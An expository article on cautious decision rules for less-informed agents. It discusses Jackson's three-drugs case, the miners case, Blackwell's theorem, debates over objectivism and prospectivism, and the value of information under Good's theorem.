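# Cautious decision rules for agents with less information than an expert

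## One choice, two decision makers, unequal information

In decision theory, a cautious decision rule favours acts with a narrow range of results, smaller steps, acts the agent can take back, or learning more before acting. Such rules are of most interest when two agents share the same aims and face the same choice, but one of them, the expert, has better evidence. In many problems the less-informed agent should take a safe act that the expert would never take, rather than guess what the expert would do and do that. In other problems it should act more boldly than the expert because it has less information. Which is right depends on the payoffs and probabilities, and the tools for working it out come from statistics, economics and medicine as much as from philosophy.

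### A doctor and three drugs

*Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) quotes a much-discussed example that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson concludes that she should prescribe A, although some moral philosophers deny that A is the right act.

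We can value partial relief at 80, a complete cure at 100 and death at −1000, ignoring the small chance that A does nothing.

| | B is the cure | C is the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Give drug A | 80 | 80 |
| Give drug B | 100 | −1000 |
| Give drug C | −1000 | 100 |

Jill thinks the two columns are equally likely. Drugs B and C therefore each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450, while drug A has a certain value of 80. Jill prescribes A, knowing that it is only the second-best drug in both columns.

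An expert who knows which drug cures the patient always gives B or C, never A. If Jill imitated the expert by guessing between B and C, she would match the expert's choice half the time and kill her patient the other half. If she gives A, she never matches the expert's choice, but she scores only 20 points less than the expert.

How sure would she have to be before B was worth the risk? Write p for the probability that B is the cure. Drug B beats drug A when 100p − 1000(1 − p) is more than 80, which means when p is above 1080/1100, or about 0.982. This is B's action threshold. Medicine has a general formula for it, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, take from a classic model by Pauker and Kassirer. Let G be what the risky act gains over the safe one if it succeeds, and H what it loses against the safe one if it fails. The risky act has the higher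 expected utility when pG is greater than (1 − p)H, so the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + G/H}$$

For Jill, G is 20 and H is 1080. Only their ratio affects the threshold, so multiplying every payoff by ten leaves it at 0.982. The formula assumes that the payoffs don't change when the probability does. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors break this assumption when they define a disease by the events that the treatment should prevent, because those events then count in both the probabilities and the payoffs.

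### What it means to know less

A state is a full description of the facts that determine each act's outcome, and Jill's problem has two states. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes an act in the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 framework as a function from states to outcomes. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. The act is living on the boat, the state is the boat's condition, and together they determine whether there will be storm damage. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the states' probabilities. A signal is whatever the agent observes before choosing, and a policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to each signal the agent may observe.

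Jill and the expert have the same three acts but different policies open to them. The expert can follow the policy "give whichever drug is the cure". Jill cannot, because she receives no signal that differs between the two states. Her only policies are to give A, give B, give C, or pick among them at random.

For cases in between, where both agents see something, the standard definition of "less informed" comes from the statistician David Blackwell. Statisticians describe a source of evidence by a table with a row for each state and a column for each signal, where each entry gives the probability of that signal in that state. They call the table an experiment. Let P be the expert's table and Q the other agent's. Then Q is a garbling of P if someone could produce Q by taking each signal from P and scrambling it, using a random process that takes no notice of the state. If M is the table of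 scrambling probabilities, the condition is

$$PM = Q$$

Such an M exists if and only if the holder of P can expect to do at least as well as the holder of Q in every decision problem, whatever the acts, payoffs and prior probabilities. This is Blackwell's theorem, as Börgers (2023) presents it in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*.

Suppose two doctors in Jill's position each have a laboratory test that tells B from C. Whichever drug is the cure, the first doctor's test is right 99 times in 100 and the second doctor's is right 90 times in 100. The first doctor could reproduce the second test by reversing her own results at random about 9 per cent of the time, so the second doctor is less informed in Blackwell's sense. If both start from even odds, a result in favour of B leaves the second doctor 90 per cent sure that B is the cure. B is then worth 90 − 100 = −10 to her, so she gives A. The same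 result leaves the first doctor 99 per cent sure, which makes B worth 99 − 10 = 89, so she gives B. The same reasoning applies to a result in favour of C, so the second doctor should always prescribe A, which the first doctor never prescribes. The two can therefore disagree this much even though the expert is sometimes wrong and the other doctor can identify the cure nine times in ten.

One half of the theorem is easy. The holder of P can always scramble her signal and then follow whatever policy the holder of Q would have followed, so she need never do worse. The harder half is showing that if P does at least as well as Q in every problem, some scrambling turns P into Q. Börgers proves this with a game. One player assigns a loss to each signal of Q in each state, trying to make a scrambled P lose more on average than Q does. The opponent chooses the scrambling. If P is never worse than Q,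 the opponent has a scrambling under which P loses no more than Q on average, whatever losses the first player chooses. If the scrambled table gave some signal a higher probability in some state than Q does, the first player could assign a loss to that entry alone and make the scrambled P lose more. So no entry exceeds its counterpart in Q, and since the rows of both tables add up to one, the tables are identical.

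Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy half of the result in general but the hard half only for problems with two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the remaining cases for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without this restriction.

The theorem sets a demanding standard for being an expert, and in many pairs of agents neither is an expert relative to the other. Suppose one test comes back negative only if C is the cure, and then only half the time, while a second comes back negative only if B is the cure, again half the time. A doctor who has only A and B gains nothing from the first test, because neither result raises the probability that B is the cure above the threshold for choosing it. The second test raises her expected utility from 80 to 85. For a colleague who has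 only A and C, only the first test helps. So neither test is a garbling of the other. Someone who knows more than Jill about one thing and less about another is not an expert relative to her in Blackwell's sense, and the two have to be compared one decision problem at a time.

The theorem is also about averages. The doctor with the 99 per cent test still kills one patient in a hundred, and that patient would have been better off seeing the less-informed doctor.

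### Forms of caution, and what resembles it

The simplest form of caution is a safe act, such as giving drug A, whose result varies little across the states the agent thinks possible. Other forms of caution depend on other conditions. Jill could take a smaller step and try a low dose of B, if a low dose of the wrong drug would do only mild harm. She could choose a reversible act, such as a treatment she can stop at the first bad sign, but she could not reverse the effect of the drug that kills. She could gather information first. Mason imagines Jill learning afterwards that the patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, and a blood test beforehand would have let her give the right one. She could ask a pharmacologist, which helps only if the pharmacologist knows more and tells her the truth. Or she could abstain and leave the skin complaint untreated.

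Abstaining is not always safe. For a patient with an infection that may or may not be deadly, the results of doing nothing vary as much as those of any drug, depending on whether the infection is deadly. Testing first is not always best either. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probability thresholds for a doctor who has a treatment and an imperfect, possibly harmful test. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test if it is in between. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

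This kind of caution differs from risk aversion. A risk-averse agent dislikes variation in outcomes, and may refuse an even bet of 100 dollars because losing the money would hurt more than winning it would please. Jill gives A because it has the highest average utility. The numbers in her table already reflect how bad she thinks death is, and she would accept any lottery over them that averaged more than 80. Two doctors with the same attitude to risk can choose differently if one has better evidence. Differences in values can also lead people with the same evidence to different choices. In the threshold that Djulbegovic and colleagues base on patients' values, doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment doubles the threshold. Whether risk aversion involves more than how a person values outcomes is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories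 of Rational Choice* (2022) lists it among four major challenges to expected utility theory, but Jill's choice does not depend on the answer.

Timidity is the fault of turning down a risk that one's own evidence and values favour. If the doctor with the 99 per cent test prescribes A, she settles for 80 when she could have expected 89. The doctor with the 90 per cent test is right to prescribe A. An observer who sees only the prescriptions cannot tell the first doctor's timidity from the second's caution, because the difference is whether the doctor's probability is above or below 0.982.

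So far the agent has faced risk in the technical sense, meaning that she has one probability she trusts for each state, as Jill has her even odds. Under ambiguity she has no such single probability, perhaps only a range, and expected utility alone may no longer tell her what to do. Under unawareness, some possibility is missing from her picture of the problem. Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* gives a test that distinguishes unawareness from disbelief. An agent who is sure that an event will not happen ignores it in her choices and puts all her weight on its opposite, but an agent who is unaware of the event chooses as if neither it nor its opposite counted for anything. Savage's framework starts from a given list of states, whereas Bjorndahl and Halpern construct the states and outcomes from descriptions in a simple language.

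### Why less information does not always mean more caution

An agent who knows less should not always act more cautiously, though Jill's case might suggest otherwise. For example, a gamble yields +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and declining it yields 0. An agent who knows only these figures expects 9 − 1 = 8 from accepting, so she always accepts. An expert who can foresee each outcome declines the gambles that would fail, which is one time in ten. The expert is more cautious than the agent and does better, with an average of 9.

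Gain and loss are equal here, so the action threshold is 0.5, and the ignorant agent's probability of success, 0.9, is well above it. Jill's probability of success, 0.5, is far below her threshold of 0.982. Ignorance favours the safe act when the agent's probability of success is below the action threshold, and the risky act when it is above. If there are several risky acts, the safe act wins only if each one's probability of success is below its own threshold. In a choice between one gamble and a sure thing, a fully informed expert takes the gamble as often as it would succeed, while an agent with no signal takes it always or never.

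At even odds, Jill should prefer A whenever the wrong drug is worth less than 60, so the harm need not be anything like death. Suppose instead that the −1000 becomes 70, so that the wrong drug works only a little less well than A. Drug B is then worth 85 at even odds, and the threshold probability for choosing it drops to one third. Jill knows no more than before, but she should now pick B or C at a guess. No evidence about the two drugs could make A her best choice, since at least one of them must have a probability of a half or more of being the right one.

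A second way of stating Blackwell's theorem explains the pattern. When Q is a garbling of P, each belief the less-informed agent can reach is a weighted average of beliefs the expert might hold. Börgers shows that a relation of this kind between the two sets of beliefs is equivalent to the garbling condition. Losing information therefore makes beliefs less extreme. Whether that makes an agent more careful depends on the range of beliefs for which the safe act is best. With the original payoffs, Jill should give C if her probability for B is below 0.018, B if it is above 0.982, and the safe option, A, anywhere between, so averaging moves her toward the safe act. In the gamble, the safe act is best only below 0.5, and averaging a few certain failures with many certain successes gives the ignorant agent a probability above that.

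Insurance has the same structure as the gamble. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) considers an owner who can insure a good against total loss at a price proportional to the cover. Below a threshold probability of loss, her best choice is to buy no cover, even though the model makes her risk-averse. An owner who knows only that losses are rare on average may therefore be right to go without. But if a report on her own house is bad enough, she should insure, so here the extra information makes her more cautious.

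In Jackson's case, the less-informed agent gives drug A, the safe option, and the expert never does, which is a stronger contrast than the agent playing safe more often than the expert. This cannot happen when there are only two acts. If the expert never has reason to prefer the safe act, then the risky act is at least as good at every belief the expert might reach. The less-informed agent's belief is an average of those beliefs, and expected utility averages in the same way, so the risky act is at least as good for that agent too. The argument can fail when there is a third act. In Jackson's case, drug B is better than A in one state and drug C is better than A in the other, so the expert never needs A. But neither B nor C is better than A on average for someone who cannot tell which state is the actual one.

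## Whether the right act depends on what you know

Jill should give drug A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better for her patient. Moral philosophers disagree about whether giving A is the right act or a wrong act that she is wise to choose. Much of the dispute is about a second example with the same structure, the miners case.

### The miners case

Flood water threatens ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers do not know which, and they have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block one, all the water runs into the other and drowns anyone there. If they block neither, the water half fills both shafts and drowns only the miner lowest down.

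| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | none die | ten die |
| Block shaft B | ten die | none die |
| Block neither | one dies | one dies |

If the two locations are equally likely, blocking either shaft leads to 5 expected deaths (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10), while blocking neither leads to one certain death. Blocking neither is the safe act. It is better unless the rescuers are more than 90 per cent sure where the miners are, but an expert who knew their location would never choose it.

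In *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), Kolodny and MacFarlane took the example from an unpublished 1988 paper by Derek Parfit, who credited it to a footnote in Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Parfit's paper came three years before Jackson published the three-drugs case.

### Three views of the right act

According to objectivism, the right act is the one that is in fact best, whatever the agent thinks. According to subjectivism, it is the one the agent believes to be best. According to prospectivism, it is the one that is best given the evidence available to the agent, which usually means the act with the highest expected value. Suppose that C is the cure, that the medical literature leaves B and C equally likely, and that a dream has convinced Jill that B is the cure. The right drug to give would then be C for an objectivist, B for a subjectivist, and A for a prospectivist.

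Authors use these labels differently. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), Graham counts both the belief view and the evidence view as subjectivist. Kolodny and MacFarlane define subjectivism by what the agent knows, which puts it closer to prospectivism.

Zimmerman (2006) rejects objectivism and subjectivism and defends a version of prospectivism. He objects that subjectivism would let agents discover their obligations simply by looking into their own minds, and that it would make even Hitler's acts right if Hitler believed they were. Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, is willing to accept the second consequence. He uses a separate term, "morally best", for what the facts favour, so he can still hold that a sincere agent did something terrible. Prospectivists reject objectivism because it conflicts with the claim that taking unreasonable risks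 is wrong, and Spelman argues that the same consideration favours subjectivism over prospectivism.

### The argument from conscientiousness

Zimmerman's main argument against objectivism, in his book *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), uses Jill's case. It has four premises:

1. A conscientious doctor in Jill's position gives drug A.
2. She knows that A is not the best act open to her.
3. A conscientious person does not knowingly do wrong.
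4. If objectivism is true, any act that is not the best is wrong.

If objectivism were true and Jill knew it, she would knowingly do wrong by giving A. A conscientious person would not knowingly do wrong, but would give A, so objectivism must be false.

Objectivists have a reply to the complaint that nobody can see all the facts. G. E. Moore argued in 1912 that a person may be justified in saying she ought to do something if it will probably turn out best. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this reply does not support blocking neither shaft, because the rescuers are certain that doing so is not the best act. They also doubt the reply in general. A driver at a blind country junction can be nearly sure that no car is coming, and therefore that speeding through would be best, but she still should not do it. Speeding through might be fine if the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision,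 even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. Facts about which act is best only rank the acts, but a choice under uncertainty also depends on how much better or worse each outcome is.

Peter Graham, in a 2010 defence of objectivism, argues that conscientious people sometimes knowingly do wrong. He thinks a person sometimes ought to do something she knows is wrong to avoid the risk of doing something even more wrong. For example, an agent might tell a lie because one of her two other options would be harmless and the other would cause a death, and she cannot tell which is which. Mason replies that this position needs degrees of wrongness. If the degrees have sizes, so that causing a death is many times more wrong than lying, then they serve the same purpose as degrees of badness, and Graham disagrees with the prospectivist only about terminology. If they are only a ranking,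 the agent cannot use them to decide how large a risk of the worse wrong is worth taking. Graham could accept the first alternative and still insist that "wrong" is the correct word for the lie.

Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, attacks the same premise with a different argument. Suppose that Jill has studied moral philosophy and her evidence makes objectivism 0.9998 likely to be true. Giving A then carries a 0.9998 risk of doing wrong, but it is still the sensible choice, given how likely the other drugs are to kill. The same holds at any higher probability short of certainty. Zimmerman accepts that a conscientious person may risk doing wrong. Smith sees no reason why such a person could accept a risk this close to certainty and yet never do what she believes is wrong.

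Smith's second objection applies Zimmerman's argument to prospectivism itself. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or prescribe treatment F or treatment G. He knows each option's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. At worst, the patient would lose the use of her right foot if he does nothing, her left hand if he prescribes F and her right hand if he prescribes G. Smith values these outcomes at −30, −110 and −160. A reliable senior colleague then tells Harry that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. Smith argues that Harry should still do nothing, since he cannot tell which treatment is better and either might leave the patient without the use of a hand. But he would then knowingly be doing what prospectivists call wrong. Zimmerman's reasoning would therefore require replacing prospectivism with a rule of minimising the worst possible loss, and could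 then require replacing that rule with one that needs even less information. Smith concludes that the argument is faulty and cannot establish any single account of obligation.

Whether Harry's case works depends on whose evidence the colleague is talking about. In Smith's illustration, the colleague has probabilities that put doing nothing at −24 and treatment F at +7, and Harry has none of these probabilities. Mason points out that for a prospectivist such as Jackson, who judges acts by the agent's own beliefs, the colleague has only reported what is best on the colleague's evidence. Mason therefore changes the example. Jill knows that a more reasonable doctor could work out, from what Jill already knows, which of two drugs cures and which kills, but she can't work it out herself. Prospectivists who judge acts by what a reasonable agent would believe must then count Jill's safe choice as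 wrong, and Mason accepts that Smith has a counterexample to any argument from guidance for their view.

Mason's own diagnosis is that talk of the conscientious person conflates what such a person would do with what she would ideally hope to do. She would honestly try to assess the situation and then do what seemed right to her, and an objectivist can agree with that. What she would ideally hope to do favours neither side, because in one sense she hopes to cure the patient and in another she hopes to act reasonably. If this is right, Jill's choice of A is no evidence against objectivism, because it shows only what a conscientious person would do.

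Mason nevertheless defends prospectivism by asking what makes an act right. She imagines a tennis player with three strategies. The first will win many points but not the match. One of the other two will bring a decisive victory and the other a heavy defeat, but the player does not know which is which. The player should gamble on one of those two, because a narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one. Jill should not gamble, because a partly cured patient is much better off than a dead one. Mason argues that if the rightness of an act depends on how much good it does, an account of rightness should include the risks, as any sensible plan for doing good would.

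Her argument does not extend to every moral theory. Suppose an agent faces three buttons. Button A kills one person. One of buttons B and C kills a thousand people and the other kills nobody, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Someone who holds an absolute rule against killing, under which all violations are equally bad, can only tell the agent to kill no one, which the agent can't do on purpose. Mason thinks such a theory has no further guidance to offer. Pressing A is a reasonable compromise only for people who think that one death is less bad than a thousand.

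*Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* reaches the same conclusion from different premises: that a normative theory can at least sometimes correctly guide action, and that this would never be possible if objectivism were true. Mason is less hopeful about such arguments, noting that an unreasonable agent may be unable to follow the prospectivist's instructions either.

### "If the miners are in shaft A"

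Kolodny and MacFarlane use the miners to raise a problem about logic. They think the rescuers would naturally accept all of these sentences:

- We ought to block neither shaft.
- If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
- If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
- The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.

Suppose the miners are in A. By modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", we ought to block A. By the same rule, supposing instead that they are in B, we ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, either we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts the first sentence.

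An objectivist avoids the contradiction by rejecting the first sentence. Someone who thinks that "ought" depends on the agent's knowledge instead rejects the two conditionals and keeps only weaker ones, on which the rescuers ought to block a shaft if they know that the miners are in it. Kolodny and MacFarlane think that both responses give up too much. They keep all four sentences and reject modus ponens as a generally valid rule for conditionals, while arguing that most everyday uses of it are still sound. The inference is suspicious here because the rescuers accept the conditional about shaft A by supposing that the miners are there and choosing as if that were settled. The miners may be in A without the rescuers knowing it, so a conclusion reached under the supposition need not hold outside it.

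Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, argues that there is no paradox to solve because the conditionals are false if "ought" means what the rescuers ought to do all things considered. Suppose that the rescuers block shaft A on a guess and the miners happen to be there. All ten survive, but the rescuers took an irresponsible risk with the miners' lives, and learning the outcome does not change that verdict. Andrić contrasts this with the case of Oedipus, where hindsight does change the verdict. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid doing so, and he decided that he had acted wrongly once he knew the facts. Andrić also argues that bystanders should blame rescuers who save ten miners by luck. If people are to blame only for what they ought not to have done, then the rescuers ought not to have blocked the shaft.

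He then explains why the conditionals sound true. "Ought" sometimes describes what would be good to have happen, as in "this earthquake ought not to have happened". If the miners are in shaft A, blocking shaft A would be the best thing to happen. The rescuers need to consider that when they weigh their options, but it does not follow that they ought to block shaft A.

Kolodny and MacFarlane could object that Andrić assumes modus ponens, the rule they reject, since the case of the lucky guess refutes the conditional only if that rule is valid. Andrić answers that the miners case was supposed to give a reason for abandoning the rule, so Kolodny and MacFarlane cannot take its failure for granted. This answer is fair, but Andrić acknowledges that his explanation is limited. He defends the evidence-based verdict only for the miners case, and Oedipus's case appears to support objectivism.

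Other writers have looked for a solution within logic. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that an adequate account of the miners case can keep modus ponens. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports a fairly broad consensus that the right account of logical consequence avoids Kolodny and MacFarlane's challenge, but offers a new counterexample to modus ponens. Recent work on the problem includes Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026).

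### The argument from advice

Suppose a rescuer concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open. An adviser who knows the miners are in shaft A tells her, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He seems to disagree with her, but if "ought" means what is best given her evidence, she was right and he has no grounds for saying "no".

One defence of the evidence-based view is that the adviser's words give the rescuer new evidence, which makes what he says true. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the two would then be talking about different bodies of evidence, so they would not disagree. They also object that if the rescuer has good reason to distrust the adviser, his words may not change what her evidence supports. What he says would then be false, even though he could reasonably believe that she ought to block shaft A.

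If the rescuer meant a subjective "ought" and the adviser an objective one, they would be talking past each other. Kolodny and MacFarlane add that two senses would not be enough. An adviser might not know where the miners are but understand how the water will flow. He might see that blocking shaft A will cost exactly one life wherever they are, and that each of the other acts will save all ten or drown all ten, depending on their location. If he tells the rescuer that she ought to block shaft A, he is recommending neither the best act given all the facts nor the best act on her evidence, so his "ought" would need a third sense. More cases would require more senses, which Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

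The hydrology case is awkward for objectivists too. The adviser knows that blocking shaft A is not the best act given all the facts, but he is still right to recommend it. Good advice here depends on the adviser's evidence, which is better than the rescuer's but still incomplete.

Graham's 2010 argument for objectivism relies on a simpler case. He has promised to turn on a light at six o'clock, and all his evidence indicates that it is not yet six. A friend who knows the time tells him that he is morally obliged to turn on the light. Graham takes this to be true, and since neither his beliefs nor his evidence supports turning on the light, he concludes that obligation depends on the facts. Mason replies that his opponents need not accept the friend's statement as strictly true. She reads it as short for "the evidence from my point of view points to turning on the light". If a knowledgeable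 colleague told Jill that she ought to prescribe B, Jill would ask what the colleague had found out, rather than call the statement false because her own evidence favours A. Mason's reading fits that response, though it does not explain why the colleague could begin with "no".

In *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, Kiesewetter (2011) defends what he calls perspectivism, the view that obligation depends on the agent's limited perspective. He accepts that perspectivists must explain why people use "ought" with reference to better evidence than the agent now has, both in their own deliberation and in advice. He argues that Zimmerman is wrong to rely on the agent's present evidence. A perspectivist could instead use the evidence the agent will have when the time comes to act. The rescuer and the adviser would then be discussing the same future choice, and the adviser could correct her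 because she will have heard him by then. Kolodny and MacFarlane resist proposals of this kind, arguing that advisers are not predicting what evidence will turn up. The rescuer who distrusts her adviser also remains a problem, since on this view his advice may still be false when she acts.

### Knowing that one ought to block some shaft

In the original case, the rescuers should do something they know is objectively wrong. Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that an agent should sometimes also refuse to do something she knows she objectively ought to do. In their version, 100 miners are in shaft A and shaft B is empty, but the rescuer thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all of them, blocking the other drowns all of them, and blocking neither kills ten.

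The rescuer knows that either she objectively ought to block A or she objectively ought to block B. Muñoz and Spencer add a principle called monotonicity: if you ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then you ought to do the other. For example, someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. Blocking A entails blocking a shaft, and so does blocking B, so she can be certain that she objectively ought to block a shaft. Yet she plainly should not block either, since the expected number of deaths if she guesses is 50.

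Muñoz and Spencer conclude that objective "oughts" lack the authority that many philosophers give them. They reject the view that an agent who knows what she objectively ought to do should do it, and consult her probabilities only about what remains undecided.

Actualists can reject monotonicity instead. They hold that whether an agent ought to do something depends on what would happen if she did it. If this rescuer blocked a shaft, she might block the empty one, and in that case she objectively ought not to block a shaft, although there is a particular shaft she ought to block. Muñoz and Spencer consider a related example by Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But he would never write it, so Jackson and Pargetter think he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer answer that the objective "ought"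 concerns a rescuer who knows all the facts, and that such a rescuer would block the correct shaft. An actualist can reply that giving her this knowledge changes what she would do, and therefore changes the case.

Actualists can draw some support from cases of advice. If the rescuer asks only whether she should block a shaft, and the adviser cannot tell her which one, Muñoz and Spencer agree that "yes" is bad advice. They treat this as a further sign that objective "oughts" are poor guides, whereas an actualist concludes that the rescuer never had the obligation. On either view, a less-informed agent's knowledge that the best act is of a certain kind is not enough to justify choosing an act of that kind if others of the same kind would be disastrous.

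Partial knowledge of the best act is sometimes enough to act on. Muñoz and Spencer describe a rescue leader who must search two caves for 100 trapped climbers and does not know which cave they are in. If the team searches the wrong cave first, 50 of them will die. Bringing snowmobiles will save ten people on the way down whichever cave the team searches first, so the leader should send them, even though she can only guess which cave to search first. The sandbags are different because blocking a shaft improves the result only if it is the correct shaft.

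### Agreement about the choice

Almost everyone in this debate would have Jill give A and the rescuers leave both shafts open. Mason names one exception, Fred Feldman, who concluded in 1986 that a doctor in such a case ought to prescribe the drug that would actually be best. Feldman later developed an account of subjective rightness to supplement his objectivism. The others agree on the safe act and differ mainly over what to call it. Mason calls it right, though not best, while Graham calls it wrong but says Jill ought to do it. Smith recognises both an objective and a subjective "ought" and allows them to conflict, whereas Zimmerman thinks Jill's question about what to do needs a single answer.

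## What it is worth to find out before acting

Jill and the rescuers had to choose on the evidence they already had. Often an agent can get more evidence first, but this takes time, money or effort, so the agent has to decide whether the evidence is worth it. To answer this, decision theorists calculate the value of the information, which is the expected utility of seeing the evidence and then choosing, minus the expected utility of choosing now.

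### Pricing a test

Write EU(a) for the expected utility of act a on the agent's present evidence, and EU(a | s) for its expected utility after she has seen signal s. A source of signals is then worth

$$VI = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a EU(a \mid s) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

VI is called the value of perfect information if the signal always reveals the state, and the value of imperfect information otherwise. Both concepts go back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966).

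If Jill chooses now, she gives drug A and scores 80. If a blood test identified the cure for certain, she would give the cure and score 100, so perfect information is worth 20 points to her. By Blackwell's theorem, no other test can be worth more. If every available test would take more than 20 points off her score, Jill can ignore them all without working out how accurate they are.

Suppose instead that a test is right 95 times in 100, whichever drug is the cure. The drug it indicates is then worth 95 − 50 = 45, less than A's 80, so Jill would give A after either result and the test is worth nothing. With the 99 per cent test, the indicated drug is worth 89, which is 9 more than A, so that test is worth 9. In general, a test that is right with probability r is worth 1100r − 1080 to Jill if r is above 0.982, her action threshold, and nothing otherwise.

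However, two of the 95 per cent tests can be worth having together, although either alone is worth nothing. If their errors are independent, they agree 90.5 per cent of the time, and when they agree Jill can be 99.7 per cent sure of the cure. When they disagree, she gives A. This policy has an expected utility of 95.35, so the pair is worth 15.35. For the same reason, a single 95 per cent test is worth 15.35 to a doctor who is already 95 per cent sure, so someone who knows more than Jill can gain more from the same evidence. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* addresses the medical version of this problem, in which a doctor must choose which tests to run and in what order.

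### Good's theorem

None of these values is negative, and the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has a negative value for an agent who will use it rationally. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, discusses the result and its exceptions. The proof is short. Let a\* be the agent's best act before she sees the signal. She can still choose a\* afterwards, so for every signal s the best act given s is at least as good as a\* given s. Averaging over the signals gives

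$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a EU(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,EU(a^* \mid s) \;=\; EU(a^*) \;=\; \max_a EU(a)$$

The first equality holds because the expected utility of an act now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible signal. The first and last expressions are equal only if a\* remains a best act whatever the signal, as drug A does with the 95 per cent test. If some possible signal would make another act strictly better than a\*, free evidence has positive value.

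The proof assumes that:

- the evidence is free, so that neither getting it nor what it shows changes the payoff of any act in any state;
- the agent is certain that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act;
- she can tell which signal she has received;
- she has a single probability for each state, and her choice of act does not affect which state is actual;
- she ranks acts by expected utility.

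Agents who face ambiguity may rationally refuse free evidence, and in a game an agent can lose by being known to have it.

### Where free evidence does harm

The theorem measures value by the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If Jill believes that a test is right 99 times in 100 when it is right only 95 times, she will give whichever drug it indicates and score 45 on average. Without the test, she would have given A and scored 80. She expected the free test to raise her score by 9, but it lowers it by 35 on average.

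Uncertainty about a test's reliability need not cause this trouble. Suppose Jill thinks a laboratory's test is equally likely to be 99 per cent or 90 per cent reliable. Its overall chance of being right is 94.5 per cent, so she should ignore the result and give A. If she could learn which kind of test it was, she would act on the result only if it came from the better one. Knowing this would raise the value of the test from zero to 4.5.

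Jill may instead doubt that she will respond rationally to the evidence. Suppose she knows that a test is right 95 times in 100, but also that she always treats a laboratory report as conclusive once she has it. By her own reckoning, the test would lower her expected utility by 35, so she should decline it even if it is free. Ye cites work by Neth on agents who are not certain that they will update rationally, and the advice to gather free evidence can fail for them. The rest of Ye's paper concerns only agents who are certain that they will respond rationally.

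Even these agents can be worse off for looking if they cannot tell what evidence they have. Ye illustrates this with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock. Its single hand points to one of four equally likely positions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. An agent who looks from a distance can rule out only the position opposite the hand. Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow add two bets. One pays 40 cents if the position is even and loses 60 cents if it is odd, and the other does the reverse. Without looking, the agent expects to lose 10 cents on either bet, so she declines both. If she looks and the hand is at 1, her evidence leaves open 4, 1 and 2. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. She also picks the losing bet at every other position, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents.

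Each position of the hand leaves open a different set of three positions, so an agent who could tell which three her evidence left open would know exactly where the hand was. The agent in the example cannot tell, so her probability after looking is not the probability of "even" given that she received this signal, and the averaging step in Good's proof fails. Whether anyone's evidence is like this is disputed. Evidence can be like this on Williamson's theory, in which evidence is knowledge and people do not always know what they know.

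Good's theorem can also fail for agents who do not maximise expected utility. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory starts from an act's worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Ye uses the square of the probability, which makes the agent risk-averse, and offers her two lotteries:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
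|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

On her present evidence, lottery 1 scores about 0.28 and lottery 2 about 0.14, so she takes lottery 1. A free experiment would reveal whether state 3 is actual. If it is, the choice of lottery makes no difference. If it is not, lottery 2 scores 1.22 and lottery 1 scores 1.11, so she would switch to lottery 2. She can foresee this, so on her present evidence she ranks doing the experiment the same as choosing lottery 2, which is below lottery 1. She therefore refuses the experiment. An agent who maximised expected utility would choose lottery 2 whether or not she did the experiment.

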